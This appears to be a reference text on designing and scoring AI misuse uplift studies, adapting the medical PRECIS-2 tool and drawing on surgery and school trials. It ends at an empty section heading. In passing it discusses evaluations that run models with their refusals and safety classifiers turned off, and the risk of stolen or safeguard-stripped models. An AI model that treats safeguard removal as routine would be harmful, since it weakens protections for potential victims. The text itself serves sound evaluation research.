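# Pragmatic and explanatory trial design in studies of AI misuse uplift

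## Uplift studies and the two questions a trial can ask

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Some researchers use such studies to find out whether programmers or lawyers work better with AI. In research on misuse, the task stands in for causing serious harm. For example, participants might try to break into a practice computer network or carry out part of a difficult laboratory procedure. Researchers compare those who have the AI system with those who do not. AI companies and governments use the results when they decide how to release a model.

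Medical researchers have run comparisons of this kind since the 1940s, and medical statisticians recognized that they can serve two purposes. An explanatory trial tests whether a treatment can work under ideal conditions, while a pragmatic trial tests whether it does work in the conditions where doctors will use it. A design that suits one purpose may suit the other badly, and uplift studies have the same problem.

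The term "human uplift study" is also a misnomer, according to Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), because some of these studies find no improvement. Their paper, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, draws on interviews with 16 researchers who have experience of running them. Organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, the British government's AI Security Institute applies it to the help that bad actors might get, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, give the most useful definition for misuse: the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm, beyond what conventional tools already allow. A chatbot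 that repeats what anyone could find with a search engine in the same time therefore provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

### Why test people as well as models

Most tests of AI systems have no human user in them. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to a model and score. By early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 was beating 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, as a researcher recalls in a post from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Nobody knew whether a novice could use the model's answers to do laboratory work, which also requires thinking of the right questions, noticing wrong answers and carrying out the procedures by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Access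 to AI models did not substantially increase participants' completion of complex procedures.

In red-teaming, human testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. But there is usually no comparison group, so red-teaming doesn't give a reliable estimate of how well the same people would have done without the model.

Governments have their own reasons for wanting this evidence. Paskov and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, that laws in California and New York require public reporting of safety evaluations, and that developers have voluntarily tied their safety measures to risk thresholds. Some of officials' questions are more about users than models. The AI Security Institute commissioned the randomised trial of 157 participants reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre,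 van Soest and colleagues, 2026) because it was unclear how the growing risk was spread among attackers below expert level. Benchmark scores can't be used to answer that question because they don't depend on who is using the model.

### How two arms isolate the effect of AI access

In the simplest design, researchers recruit one group of people and split it at random into an AI arm, which gets the system, and a control arm, which works without it, usually with ordinary internet access. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a pilot study of work tasks in similar terms, with two comparable groups from one population, only one of which had a language model.

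Ideally, researchers would observe the same person attempting the same task with and without AI at the same moment. Because they can't, they use the control arm's average result to estimate how participants with AI would have done without it. If participants chose their own arm, motivated and technically able people might be more likely to choose AI, and any difference in results would reflect their ability as well as the AI's help. Random assignment avoids this bias because it doesn't depend on ability, motivation or any other trait. So if 30 of 100 people succeed with AI and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the best estimate is that access to AI raised the success rate by ten percentage points.

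This holds on average over many trials, but one small trial can still put more of the able people in one arm by chance. Participants in the control arm also have to go without the AI help that the trial is testing. A patient in a drug trial can rarely get the drug outside the trial, whereas a participant in an uplift study may have a chatbot on their phone. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a much bigger problem for that reason.

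Even a perfectly executed split of participants doesn't establish that a trial's result applies elsewhere. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a successful trial of AI-assisted diagnosis supports the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that the researchers tested, and that extending the result to other settings takes further evidence. In *Making trials matter*, Treweek and Zwarenstein (2009) write that a medical trial can be free of bias and still have no relevance beyond the people and place where it happened.

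### A drug before radiotherapy

*Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials* (Schwartz and Lellouch, 1967) is the classic account of why trials differ in purpose. Its example is a drug meant to make tumours more sensitive to radiation. Patients take it for 30 days and then have radiotherapy. The control group has radiotherapy alone, so the researchers must decide what that group does for those 30 days.

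An explanatory trial tests whether the drug sensitises tumours. The control group waits so that both groups start radiotherapy on the same day, and the drug is the only difference between them. A pragmatic trial is meant to help choose a treatment for the next patient, so the control group starts radiotherapy at once, as patients who don't take the drug do in practice. This design compares two whole courses of treatment and counts the month's delay as a drawback of the drug.

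A hypothetical example shows how the two trials can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose radiotherapy controls the tumour in 50 of 100 patients treated immediately, but in only 35 of 100 treated after a month, because the cancer has grown. If patients take the drug during that month, radiotherapy controls the tumour in 45 of 100. The explanatory trial compares 45 with 35 and shows that the drug works. The pragmatic trial compares 45 with 50 and shows that patients do better with immediate radiotherapy and no drug. Both conclusions are correct. The drug does sensitise tumours, but not enough to make up for the delay, so doctors should not prescribe it this way.

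Sometimes one design answers both questions. If the explanatory trial had found no benefit, that would also have settled the practical question, since nobody should accept a month's delay for nothing. If the pragmatic trial had favoured the drug despite the delay, that would have been good evidence of sensitisation, provided that waiting does not itself help. But researchers cannot know beforehand that they will get one of these results. *The differences and overlaps between 'explanatory' and 'pragmatic' controlled trials* (Glasziou, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) notes that no two-arm trial can be relied on to answer both questions here, though a three-arm trial with both kinds of control group could.

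The two kinds of trial differ in more than their control groups. In Schwartz and Lellouch's explanatory trial, the researchers define the treatments strictly and choose the patients most likely to reveal a difference. In their pragmatic trial, the treatments are flexible, and the patients come from the group to which the researchers want to apply the result. Armitage (1998), in *Attitudes in Clinical Trials*, adds that the measures of success also differ, with explanatory trials using tumour regression or a biochemical change and pragmatic trials using relief of symptoms or length of survival.

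### The vocabulary of trials

*Efficacy* is the effect of a treatment under ideal conditions, and *effectiveness* is its effect in ordinary use. If a drug adds 30 cures per 100 patients when nurses supervise every dose, and 12 per 100 when patients take it home, its efficacy is 30 percentage points and its effectiveness is 12. However, the US Food and Drug Administration treats the two words as interchangeable, as Muthumaraswamy, Baggott and colleagues (2025) note in *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention*.

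The *risk ratio* is the success rate in the AI arm divided by the success rate in the control arm, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of the AI arm and 6.6% of the control arm completed the main set of laboratory tasks, which gives a risk ratio of about 0.8.

A *surrogate outcome* is an easily measured result that stands in for the one that matters. If AI access doubles scores on a written biology test from 30% to 60%, but 5% of people succeed in the laboratory with or without it, the test was a poor surrogate. Much of the evidence on uplift uses surrogate outcomes. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, novices' performance on one test of knowledge about pathogens rose about fourfold with AI, but the study involved no laboratory work.

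People in the AI arm do not always use the AI, and there are two common ways to handle this. An *intention-to-treat analysis* keeps every randomised participant in the assigned arm, whatever that participant did. A *per-protocol analysis* counts only participants who followed the study plan closely enough. In an invented trial with 100 people in each arm, 60 people in the AI arm use the system properly and 18 of them succeed, while the other 40 barely use it and 2 succeed. In the control arm, 10 people succeed. The intention-to-treat analysis compares success rates of 20% and 10%, while the per-protocol analysis compares 30% and 10%.

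It is also misleading. People who persist with the AI may be more capable or determined people who would have done better anyway. The control arm contains similar people, but we can't identify them. Armitage describes a simple solution, which is to assume that people who would ignore the AI do equally well in either arm. The control arm should then contain about 40 of them, with 2 successes. That leaves 8 successes among the 60 who would have used the AI, or 13%.

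| Analysis of the invented trial | AI arm | Control arm | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Per-protocol | 30% | 10% | 3.0 |
| Adjusted for people who ignored the AI | 30% | 13% | 2.25 |

The adjusted figure estimates efficacy among people who use the system, and it depends on the assumption. Glasziou and colleagues stress that, unlike the per-protocol figure, it cannot create an effect where the intention-to-treat analysis finds none. They would also drop the term "per-protocol" because they find it confusing. They recommend intention-to-treat as the main analysis for both explanatory and pragmatic trials, with adjustments for non-use as a supplement.

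Last, *statistical power* is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size. Muthumaraswamy and colleagues calculate that a two-arm trial needs 170 people for a 90% chance of detecting a moderate effect, a gap between the arms of half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). For a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, it needs 465. Trials need far more people when success is rare. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 people in each arm. The studies discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had a median of 110 participants in total. In a trial of that size, a finding of "no significant difference" on a rare outcome is compatible with a doubling of the success rate.

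### The two questions in misuse

In a misuse study, the explanatory question is whether a model can enable a person to do the task under ideal conditions. The participants would be motivated and have a good grounding in AI tools. The researchers would turn off the model's safeguards, the refusals and filters that limit what a released system will help with, and would put effort into elicitation, which means getting the best help the model can give. The pragmatic question is whether the model enables the people who would actually try the task. They would use the released version, with its safeguards on, and whatever skill and patience they had.

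The time it takes to learn to use the model well is a fairly close counterpart to Schwartz and Lellouch's 30 days. Suppose the AI arm spends a week on training. If the aim is to isolate what the model contributes, the control arm should also wait a week before starting the task. If the aim is to find out whether a would-be attacker gains by turning to AI, the control arm should start at once, because an attacker without AI would. Participants' expectations also matter differently in the two designs. Participants know whether they have the AI, and those who have it may try harder because they believe it will help. That extra effort counts as contamination in an explanatory trial, but as part of the effect of AI access in a pragmatic one.

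Pragmatic trials are harder to run for misuse uplift than for medicine. A doctor can recruit the patients who will later take the drug, but researchers cannot recruit terrorists or criminal hackers, so they use students and professionals, who have different motives and much less at stake. The conditions of ordinary use also change. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well users perform a task with AI today with how well they would perform it a few years after a model's release, once they had become much better at using it. A strictly pragmatic trial measures today's performance. Anyone worried about later performance needs either a forecast or a trial that gives participants more skill than today's users have, which is a step towards the explanatory design.

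An uplift study can be pragmatic in some ways and explanatory in others. Schwartz and Lellouch themselves ended their paper by conceding that most real problems contain elements of both, and Armitage thought that the two attitudes usually coexist and conflict within a single trial. Sometimes the mixture is deliberate, as in a cholesterol trial cited by Glasziou and colleagues, which randomised 9,000 patients in a broadly pragmatic design and took detailed artery measurements from 400 of them to study how the drug worked. The mixture can also arise because individual features differ. For example, an uplift study might let participants use the AI however they like, which is pragmatic, and then score them on a written test, which is explanatory. Medical researchers therefore rate each feature of a design separately, using a tool called PRECIS-2.

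## The PRECIS-2 tool and how to score an uplift study with it

PRECIS-2 (PRagmatic Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary) helps researchers decide how explanatory or pragmatic a trial should be. They score nine design features, called domains, from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic), and mark the scores on a wheel with nine spokes. The scores form a small shape around the hub if the trial is very explanatory, and reach the rim if it is very pragmatic. A group of 25 trialists and methodologists built the first version between 2005 and 2008, but it had no rating scale and users wanted more guidance. Loudon, Treweek and colleagues (2015) published the revised version in *The PRECIS-2 tool* after consulting more than 80 trialists, clinicians and policymakers. By 2020 researchers had used it to help design over 500 trials, according to Norton, Loudon and colleagues (2021) in *Designing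 provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent*.

Uplift studies have no tool of their own comparable to PRECIS-2. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, notes that these studies lack design standards and suggests borrowing from fields that routinely experiment on people.

Loudon and colleagues describe four steps. Researchers first decide whether their question is explanatory or pragmatic. Next, they imagine the most explanatory and the most pragmatic choice they could make in each of the nine domains. They then score the choices they actually favour, leaving a domain blank if they are unsure. Last, they compare the finished wheel with their original purpose and change the design where the two don't match. The exercise is meant to catch researchers designing an explanatory trial by default when their aim is to inform a practical decision, a mistake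 Schwartz and Lellouch had already noticed in the 1960s.

### What a score measures

A PRECIS-2 score describes how well a trial matches the setting where someone intends to apply its result. Running a trial only in a country's most specialised intensive care units is a pragmatic choice of setting if the researchers want to guide treatment in those units, but an explanatory one if they want to guide treatment in all intensive care units. Norton and colleagues add that a pragmatic trial doesn't have to apply everywhere, as long as its participants and clinics represent the population that the result is for.

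Extra resources normally lower a trial's score, but not if the treatment needs them to work. For example, an exercise programme for new mothers might succeed only because it comes with childcare. The childcare is then part of the programme, and the researchers should describe it that way in the protocol. Anyone who later adopts the programme would have to provide childcare too, so it doesn't lower the score.

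The tool also assumes that one of two arms receives usual care with no changes. If that isn't so, the arms need separate scores for organisation and for the two kinds of flexibility. This matters a good deal for uplift studies, where the control arm may not match usual practice. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, filters kept the control arm from using chatbots and the AI summaries that search engines now show. The filters made the comparison clean but the control arm artificial, because few people still search the internet without these tools. Researchers told Paskov and colleagues that other studies have given their control groups human experts or alternative software, so two control arms with the same name may have had quite different help.

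### A target scenario in place of usual care

Medical researchers can find out what usual care is by visiting clinics and reading records. Norton and colleagues recommend describing it at the outset and tracking how it changes. Nobody can do this for misuse, because people who attempt serious harm are rare and secretive, and the attempts that become known may not be typical. A scorer who leaves the comparison vague can make almost any study look pragmatic by imagining a suitable attacker afterwards.

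Before scoring a study, someone has to state the target scenario, which is the user, AI system, resources and setting to which the result is meant to apply. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a related template for well-scoped claims. It requires researchers to state the population and task, the kind of AI access, the comparison and the study period, and to say that anything beyond this needs more evidence. The template describes the conditions that produced a result, and the PRECIS-2 scores describe how far those conditions are from the target scenario.

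Some studies already name part of their target. Aguirre and colleagues, for example, wanted to learn about "lower-skilled threat actors". That phrase identifies the user but doesn't specify which models such people would have, what else they could afford or how long they would keep trying.

The standard target for every case in this reference is **a novice working alone with publicly released models**. In full:

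- The user is an adult with no training in the relevant field and no expert helper.
- The AI system is any model that the public can use at the time of the study, with the safeguards it was released with.
- The resources are the ordinary internet and whatever a private person can buy.
- The setting is a home or other private space, with no supervisor and no fixed deadline.

The alternative is the same person with everything except the AI. This target suits the many studies that recruit novices, and using one target throughout makes the scores comparable. It isn't a forecast of who is most likely to cause harm, and a well-designed study can score low if it was built around a different target.

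### The nine domains

The following questions and anchors for medical trials come from Loudon and colleagues and from the *PRECIS-2 toolkit*, a short guide for users.

| Domain | Question | What earns a 1 | What earns a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | How similar are participants to the people who would get the treatment in usual care? | Many exclusions, or entry tests that ordinary clinics don't use | Anyone who would be offered the treatment anyway |
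| Recruitment | How much extra effort goes into finding participants? | Advertisements, targeted letters and payments | Patients join at their ordinary appointments |
| Setting | How different is the place from where patients usually get care? | A single centre, or only specialist ones | The same kinds of places |
| Organisation | How different are the staff, expertise and resources? | Extra staff, training and equipment | Existing staff and resources |
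| Flexibility of delivery | How much freedom do providers have, compared with usual care? | A strict protocol, with checks that providers follow it | Providers decide the details as usual |
| Flexibility of adherence | How much freedom do patients have, compared with usual care? | Pressure to comply, and exclusion of people who don't | Ordinary encouragement only |
| Follow-up | How much more closely do researchers track participants? | Frequent, long visits and extensive measurement | No more contact than usual |
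| Primary outcome | How much does the main result matter to patients? | A surrogate outcome such as a blood test | Something patients obviously care about |
| Primary analysis | How much of the data does the main analysis include? | Only people who followed the protocol | Everyone, in the arm they were assigned to |

Even a trial that its researchers call pragmatic can be explanatory in some domains. The toolkit gives one such trial, a British study of ibuprofen, paracetamol and steam for respiratory infections, a 5 on seven of the nine domains. The trial gets a 3 for organisation, because the researchers handed out information sheets and needed extra staff to collect results. It gets a 2 for follow-up, because they telephoned patients whom nobody would have contacted in usual care.

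*Eligibility and recruitment.* Loudon and colleagues give a trial of early treatment for Bell's palsy, a form of facial paralysis, only a 2 for eligibility because a senior hospital specialist had to confirm a diagnosis that family doctors usually make themselves. For an uplift study, the eligibility score depends on how closely participants resemble the target user. If the target user is a novice, a study that admits only doctoral biologists gets a 1, and one that admits nearly any untrained adult gets a 5. No study can admit people who intend harm, so it makes more sense to compare participants with the target user on training, skill and familiarity with AI, but not motive.

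Recruitment scores do little to distinguish uplift studies, because nearly all of them should score 1 or 2. Researchers have to advertise for participants and usually pay them, whereas a would-be attacker starts without being asked. To score 5, a study would have to find people who had already begun a similar task on their own.

*Setting and organisation.* For a biology task, a single purpose-built laboratory scores 1 for setting, and the novice's own workspace would score 5. Computer tasks can come closer to 5 because participants can do them at home on their own machines. Organisation covers whatever the researchers add that the target user would lack, such as lessons in prompting, free materials, an expert on call, or a model with its safeguards removed. A study that adds all of these scores 1, and one that adds only ordinary access to AI scores 5. The rule about essential resources also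 applies here, so a paid chatbot subscription doesn't lower the score, because AI access is the intervention.

PRECIS-2 scores two kinds of flexibility, in delivery and in adherence. In medicine, delivery is mainly about what the doctor does and adherence about what the patient does. An uplift study has no doctor between the participant and the model, so the two have to be divided differently. Trials whose participants are health professionals pose a similar problem and had confused users of PRECIS-2, so Norton and colleagues adapted the tool, renaming several domains and writing new questions and anchors.

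For uplift studies, delivery can cover everything the researchers fix about the AI help: the models, the prompts, the hours of access and the other sources participants may use. A study scores 1 on delivery if participants give scripted prompts to one model in a fixed session, and 5 if they can freely use any released model at any hour. Adherence can cover whether participants have to use the AI and keep working. A study scores 1 on adherence if it requires a minimum number of prompts and drops people who fall short, and 5 if people can ignore the AI or give up.

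*Follow-up.* Real attackers don't have their screens recorded or receive weekly questionnaires. A study that monitors participants closely and stops after an afternoon scores 1, while one that leaves them alone for months and checks only the final result scores 5. PRECIS-2 has no domain for the time participants are given to do a task, because patients aren't usually set tasks. Follow-up is the most natural place to count that time.

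*Primary outcome.* Loudon and colleagues illustrate this domain with a programme to prevent falls among elderly people. The trial should count falls, because patients care about those more directly than about bone density or muscle strength. In an uplift study, participants have no personal stake in whether a laboratory sample passes a test. Potential victims do have a stake, so the score should depend on how close the outcome is to the harm. A set of benchmark questions, as in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, scores 1. Hands-on completion of a harmless but similar task scores around the middle. A 5 would require measuring the harm itself, which no ethical study can do, so the practical maximum is 4.

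*Primary analysis* is scored as it is in medicine. An intention-to-treat analysis scores 5, and a per-protocol analysis scores at or near the explanatory end of the scale.

### One trial scored against three targets

The trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much the scores depend on the target. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The three columns below give scores for the AI arm. The first uses the standard target, the second replaces the novice with a trained scientist who has a laboratory, and the third keeps the novice but assumes a model without safeguards.

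| Domain | Relevant features of the trial | Novice, released models | Trained scientist, released models | Novice, model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | At most two weeks of hands-on experience; available for the whole study | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Recruitment | Advertisements and hourly pay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Setting | One fully equipped laboratory | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Organisation | Four hours of AI training, materials supplied, models without safety classifiers | 2 | 3 | 3 |
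| Flexibility of delivery | Free choice among three companies' models, but only during sessions | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Flexibility of adherence | No required amount of AI use; attendance monitored, bonus for completing the study | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Follow-up | Eight weeks, with chats and searches recorded | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Primary outcome | Practical tasks that stand in for a harmful one | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Primary analysis | All 153 participants as randomised | 5 | 5 | 5 |

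If the target is a scientist, eligibility falls from 4 to 1, because the entry rule excluded the people of interest. The setting becomes more realistic, though it is still a single site. Organisation rises by a point because a scientist would already have the materials. The outcome becomes less relevant because a scientist has less trouble with basic laboratory tasks and would want help with something harder.

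Changing the model affects only the organisation score. The researchers used models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. This departs from the standard target. If the concern is a stolen model, or one whose safeguards a user has removed, the missing classifiers are part of the intervention and no longer count against the score, but the training and free materials still do.

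The control arm deserves a 2 for delivery because its members couldn't use AI, post questions on forums or message anyone for advice, whereas a real novice without AI could ask other people.

Averaging the nine scores would be a mistake because an average near the middle could come from a study that is moderately realistic throughout, or from one with realistic participants and an irrelevant outcome.

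### Giving harm its best chance to appear

Loudon and colleagues describe an explanatory trial as one that gives a treatment its "best shot" at showing a benefit. The usual worry is that such trials overstate the benefit doctors will see when they prescribe the treatment to patients outside the trial.

An explanatory misuse study gives the model its best chance to increase people's ability to cause harm. If the result is misleading, it probably makes the model look more dangerous than it is for ordinary users. A pragmatic trial is more likely to understate the danger, because unpractised users and working safeguards hide what the model could do for someone more determined. This is the error that should worry a safety researcher. A company that wants to release its model has a reason to prefer the pragmatic design, whereas a drug company has a reason to prefer the explanatory one.

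However, the features that lower a PRECIS-2 score can push an uplift result either way. Medical researchers usually choose explanatory features to help the treatment work, whereas uplift researchers often accept artificial features for reasons of safety, cost or control. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the missing classifiers favoured the AI arm, but the ban on using AI outside sessions may have held it back. The researchers warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, because users will become more skilled and developers will build better tools around the models. It is therefore worth asking whether the feature behind each low score makes uplift easier or harder to see.

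### Reliability and criticisms

Loudon, Zwarenstein and colleagues (2017), in *The PRECIS-2 tool has good interrater reliability and reasonable discriminant validity*, tested whether different people give a trial the same scores. They had 19 experienced raters from seven countries score trials from a set of 15 protocols. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their scores for the same trial are no more alike than their scores for different trials. The coefficient was above 0.65 for seven of the nine domains and highest for eligibility, at 0.89. It was 0.60 for recruitment and 0.57 for adherence, and the confidence interval for adherence was 0.04 to 0.88. The raters said that protocols often contained too little information on these two domains.

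Agreement between individuals was probably lower than these figures suggest. One of the study's confidence intervals goes down to −0.54, which is possible only if the coefficients describe the average of a group's scores. Averages vary less than individual scores, so by the standard conversion, a coefficient of 0.80 for the average of 12 raters corresponds to about 0.25 for one rater.

The same study tested whether the scores could separate pragmatic trials from explanatory ones. Two of its authors sorted the 15 trials into the two groups, agreeing on 12 before discussion, and checked how well each domain's score predicted the sorting. Every domain predicted it slightly better than chance, but all nine confidence intervals included chance. The final journal title calls this validity "modest" instead of "reasonable", which is fairer.

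The authors reply that this was a worst-case test, because PRECIS-2 is meant for teams designing their own trials, who know the details and can talk through their disagreements. There is some evidence that talking helps. When a team of seven used the original PRECIS to plan a trial, the typical spread of their scores fell from 1.16 points to 0.61 after discussion. This is a good defence of using the tool to design trials, but a weaker one of using it to score other people's finished studies. Dal-Ré and colleagues (2018), in *Real-world evidence*, also think readers will find such scoring very difficult, because they can't easily tell how close a trial came to ordinary practice. Scoring published uplift studies is harder still, because they often omit details for security reasons.

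The scores of uplift studies in this reference were assigned for it, after the fact and by someone outside the study teams. A one-point difference between two studies means little, but a three-point gap usually reflects an obvious difference, such as a written test in one study and laboratory work in the other. If a paper doesn't describe a feature, the score should be left blank. The toolkit allows a 3 for missing information in reviews of published trials, but readers could mistake that for a real middle score.

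Other critics have questioned what "generalisable" means and how a trial's pragmatic features relate to its internal validity, meaning its freedom from bias. In response, *PRECIS-2 helps researchers design more applicable RCTs* (Zwarenstein, Treweek and Loudon, 2017) treats generalisability as another word for applicability. Loudon and colleagues had already said in 2015 that the tool measures only applicability and that readers should assess bias by other means. Applicability and freedom from bias can conflict. If participants in the control arm work at home without supervision, the study gets high scores for setting and adherence, but some of them may use a chatbot, and the comparison between the arms will then underestimate the effect of AI access.

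## Treatments, school programmes and medical chatbots outside ideal conditions

PRECIS-2 scores describe how far a trial's conditions are from ordinary ones, but not how much those conditions changed the result. To find that out, researchers have to measure the effect again in ordinary use. Nobody can do this for serious misuse, but researchers have done it for surgery and school programmes, and have made a looser comparison for chatbots that give medical advice.

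### Selected patients and selected surgeons

Many drug trials lose patients before randomisation. HOPE, a trial of the heart drug ramipril, had a long list of exclusions, followed by a run-in period to see how the remaining patients coped. Nearly one in ten of them were then excluded because they didn't follow the treatment, had side effects or withdrew consent. Treweek and Zwarenstein imagine a doctor unsure what to make of the result, especially because the trial compared ramipril with a placebo and not with aspirin. Some run-ins even select for a good response to the drug. *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials* (Rothwell, 2006) describes an Alzheimer's trial that gave tacrine to 632 patients and admitted only the 215 who improved on it to the main comparison. An uplift study would do the same if it held a practice session and kept only the people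 whom the AI had helped.

Trials can also select the people who provide the treatment, so ordinary providers may get worse results. Carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck, prevents some strokes in later years but can itself cause a stroke or kill the patient. The ACAS trial tested it in people without symptoms. The organisers accepted only surgeons with excellent safety records, rejecting 40% of applicants, and later barred surgeons whose patients did badly in the trial. Rothwell attributes much of the benefit in ACAS to the resulting low operative risk. In a pooled analysis of 46 sets of surgical results published in the five years after the trial, deaths from the operation were eight times as common as in ACAS, and strokes and deaths combined were about three times as common.

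As an invented example, suppose the operation prevents 7 later strokes per 100 patients and causes a stroke or death in 2, for a net benefit of 5 per 100. If less skilled surgeons cause a stroke or death in 6, the net benefit falls to 1, even though the operation still clears arteries just as well.

*Comparative Effectiveness of Carotid Endarterectomy vs Initial Medical Therapy* estimates the benefit of early surgery in routine care from the records of 5,221 patients without symptoms. Surgery reduced strokes over five years by less than half as much as in the original trials. Once the analysis allowed for patients who died of other causes, the reduction was no longer statistically significant. This estimate is less reliable than a trial's because the patients weren't randomised.

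Less careful selection of surgeons is only part of the explanation, because medical treatment had also improved. When ACAS took place, few patients had the high-intensity statins and close control of blood pressure that are now standard. *Modern Management of Asymptomatic Carotid Stenosis* cites several recent groups of patients treated with medicine alone who had strokes at a rate below 1% a year, which leaves few strokes for even an excellent surgeon to prevent. Brott, Howard and colleagues (2025), in *Medical management and revascularization for asymptomatic carotid stenosis*, found no significant benefit from adding endarterectomy to intensive medical treatment, but adding a stent, a small tube that holds the artery open, did lower the risk.

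Making a trial more pragmatic doesn't guarantee that its result will apply more widely. Rothwell's example is a European trial of the same operation in patients who had recently had symptoms. The typical delay between last symptoms and entry to the trial was over two months in Britain and three weeks in Belgium and the Netherlands. Surgery prevents strokes mainly when it is done soon after symptoms, so its effect differed greatly between the slow and fast centres, and an average across all centres would have misled doctors in both. An uplift study that mixes complete novices with experienced programmers could produce an equally unhelpful average.

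### What happened when schools tried promising programmes again

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in English schools, separates efficacy trials from effectiveness trials in its funding. Its *Evaluators Guide* (2025) describes a sequence that starts with a pilot to see whether a programme is feasible. An efficacy trial follows, in which the developers often train the teachers themselves. If the results are promising, the EEF funds an effectiveness trial of a version suitable for national use, in many more schools.

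*Scale-up of EEF efficacy trials to effectiveness trials* (Maxwell, Stiell and colleagues, 2021) compared the efficacy and effectiveness trials of seven programmes. The effect sizes below are differences between the groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Programme | Efficacy trial: effect (schools) | Effectiveness trial: effect (schools) |
|---|---|---|
| Catch Up Literacy | 0.12 (85) | 0.01 (152) |
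| Catch Up Numeracy | 0.21 (54) | −0.04 (151) |
| Grammar for Writing | 0.17 (53) | −0.02 (155) |
| Mathematical Reasoning | 0.08 (55) | 0.08 (169) |
| Switch-on Reading | 0.24 (15) | 0.00 (190) |
| Thinking, Doing, Talking Science | 0.22 (40) | 0.01 (205) |
| Improving Writing Quality | 0.74 (26) | 0.01 (84) |
| **Average** | **0.25** | **0.01** |

Weaker delivery is the obvious explanation. In four of the programmes, the developers trained teachers themselves in the first trial, but in the later one they trained other people to do it. The trainers for Improving Writing Quality got half a day of training. Its developer assumed they already understood self-regulation, the theory behind the programme, and later found that they did not. Some developers also took the EEF's request for "real world conditions" to mean that they should not check quality closely. Maxwell and colleagues point out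 that organisations used to working at this scale normally do check, so these trials may have been run less well than an ordinary national programme. An uplift study could make the same mistake by forbidding participants to read free prompting guides that any real user can find.

But delivery can't be the whole explanation. The team behind the two Catch Up programmes said they had worked the same way both times, with trainers they had already accredited, yet the effects still disappeared. Four of the seven programmes, including both Catch Up programmes, had moved to children at a different stage of school. Two of the efficacy trials also randomised individual pupils, while all the effectiveness trials randomised groups, which tends to produce smaller effects.

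Effects can also be expected to shrink for a statistical reason. Suppose a programme's true effect is 0.10, and a small trial estimates it with a standard error of 0.10. The estimate has to reach about 0.20 to be statistically significant, so any trial that makes the programme look promising will overstate its effect by a factor of about two or more. If funders repeat only the promising trials, the second result will usually be smaller, even if the programme hasn't changed. *Quantifying “Promising Trials Bias” in Randomized Controlled Trials in Education* (2022) estimates that 22 promising EEF trials exaggerated effects by an average factor of 1.5, 3.1 or 5.6, depending on which earlier research supplies the assumed true effects.

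Dividing the average of 0.25 by those factors gives 0.16, 0.08 and 0.05. This calculation is rough because the two sets of trials only partly overlap, but it suggests that selection could account for about 35% to 85% of the fall. The EEF's wider results also make it hard to attribute the whole fall to everyday conditions. Across all its trials, those classed as efficacy trials had an average effect of only 0.04, compared with 0.09 for effectiveness trials, although Maxwell and colleagues warn that the classification was sometimes ambiguous. Uplift research will have the same selection problem if governments and companies repeat only the studies with alarming results.

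Most of these trials were also imprecise. Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, report that the typical 95% confidence interval in large American and English education trials is 0.24 standard deviations wide, while the typical effect on a broad test is about 0.10. A result of 0.01 with an interval that wide is compatible with a useful effect. They conclude that randomised experiments in education are better suited to testing theories than to helping schools choose which programme to buy.

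Mathematical Reasoning kept its small effect when a national mathematics centre took over delivery. The Nuffield Early Language Intervention is a stronger example because researchers have tested it at three stages. Teaching assistants give scripted language sessions to the four- and five-year-olds in each class who need them most. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Nuffield Early Language Intervention (NELI)* page reports two months of extra progress from the 20-week version in the efficacy trial, three months in an effectiveness trial in 193 schools, and four months when the government offered it nationally.

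The programme probably didn't get better at each stage. The national evaluation measured progress with a language test linked to NELI, and children in the effectiveness trial had also gained four months on that test. *Impact Evaluation of Nuffield Early Language Intervention (NELI) Wave Two* (Smith, Staunton and colleagues, 2023) reports a national effect of 0.29, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.47. The evaluation had no randomised control group, and 31% of pupils were missing from the final analysis. Still, the effect persisted even though schools delivered only about 11 of the 20 weeks on average and staff had trained online. The scripts may be part of the reason, since they make teaching assistants less dependent on the developers' expertise.

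### Chatbots that knew more than their users could get from them

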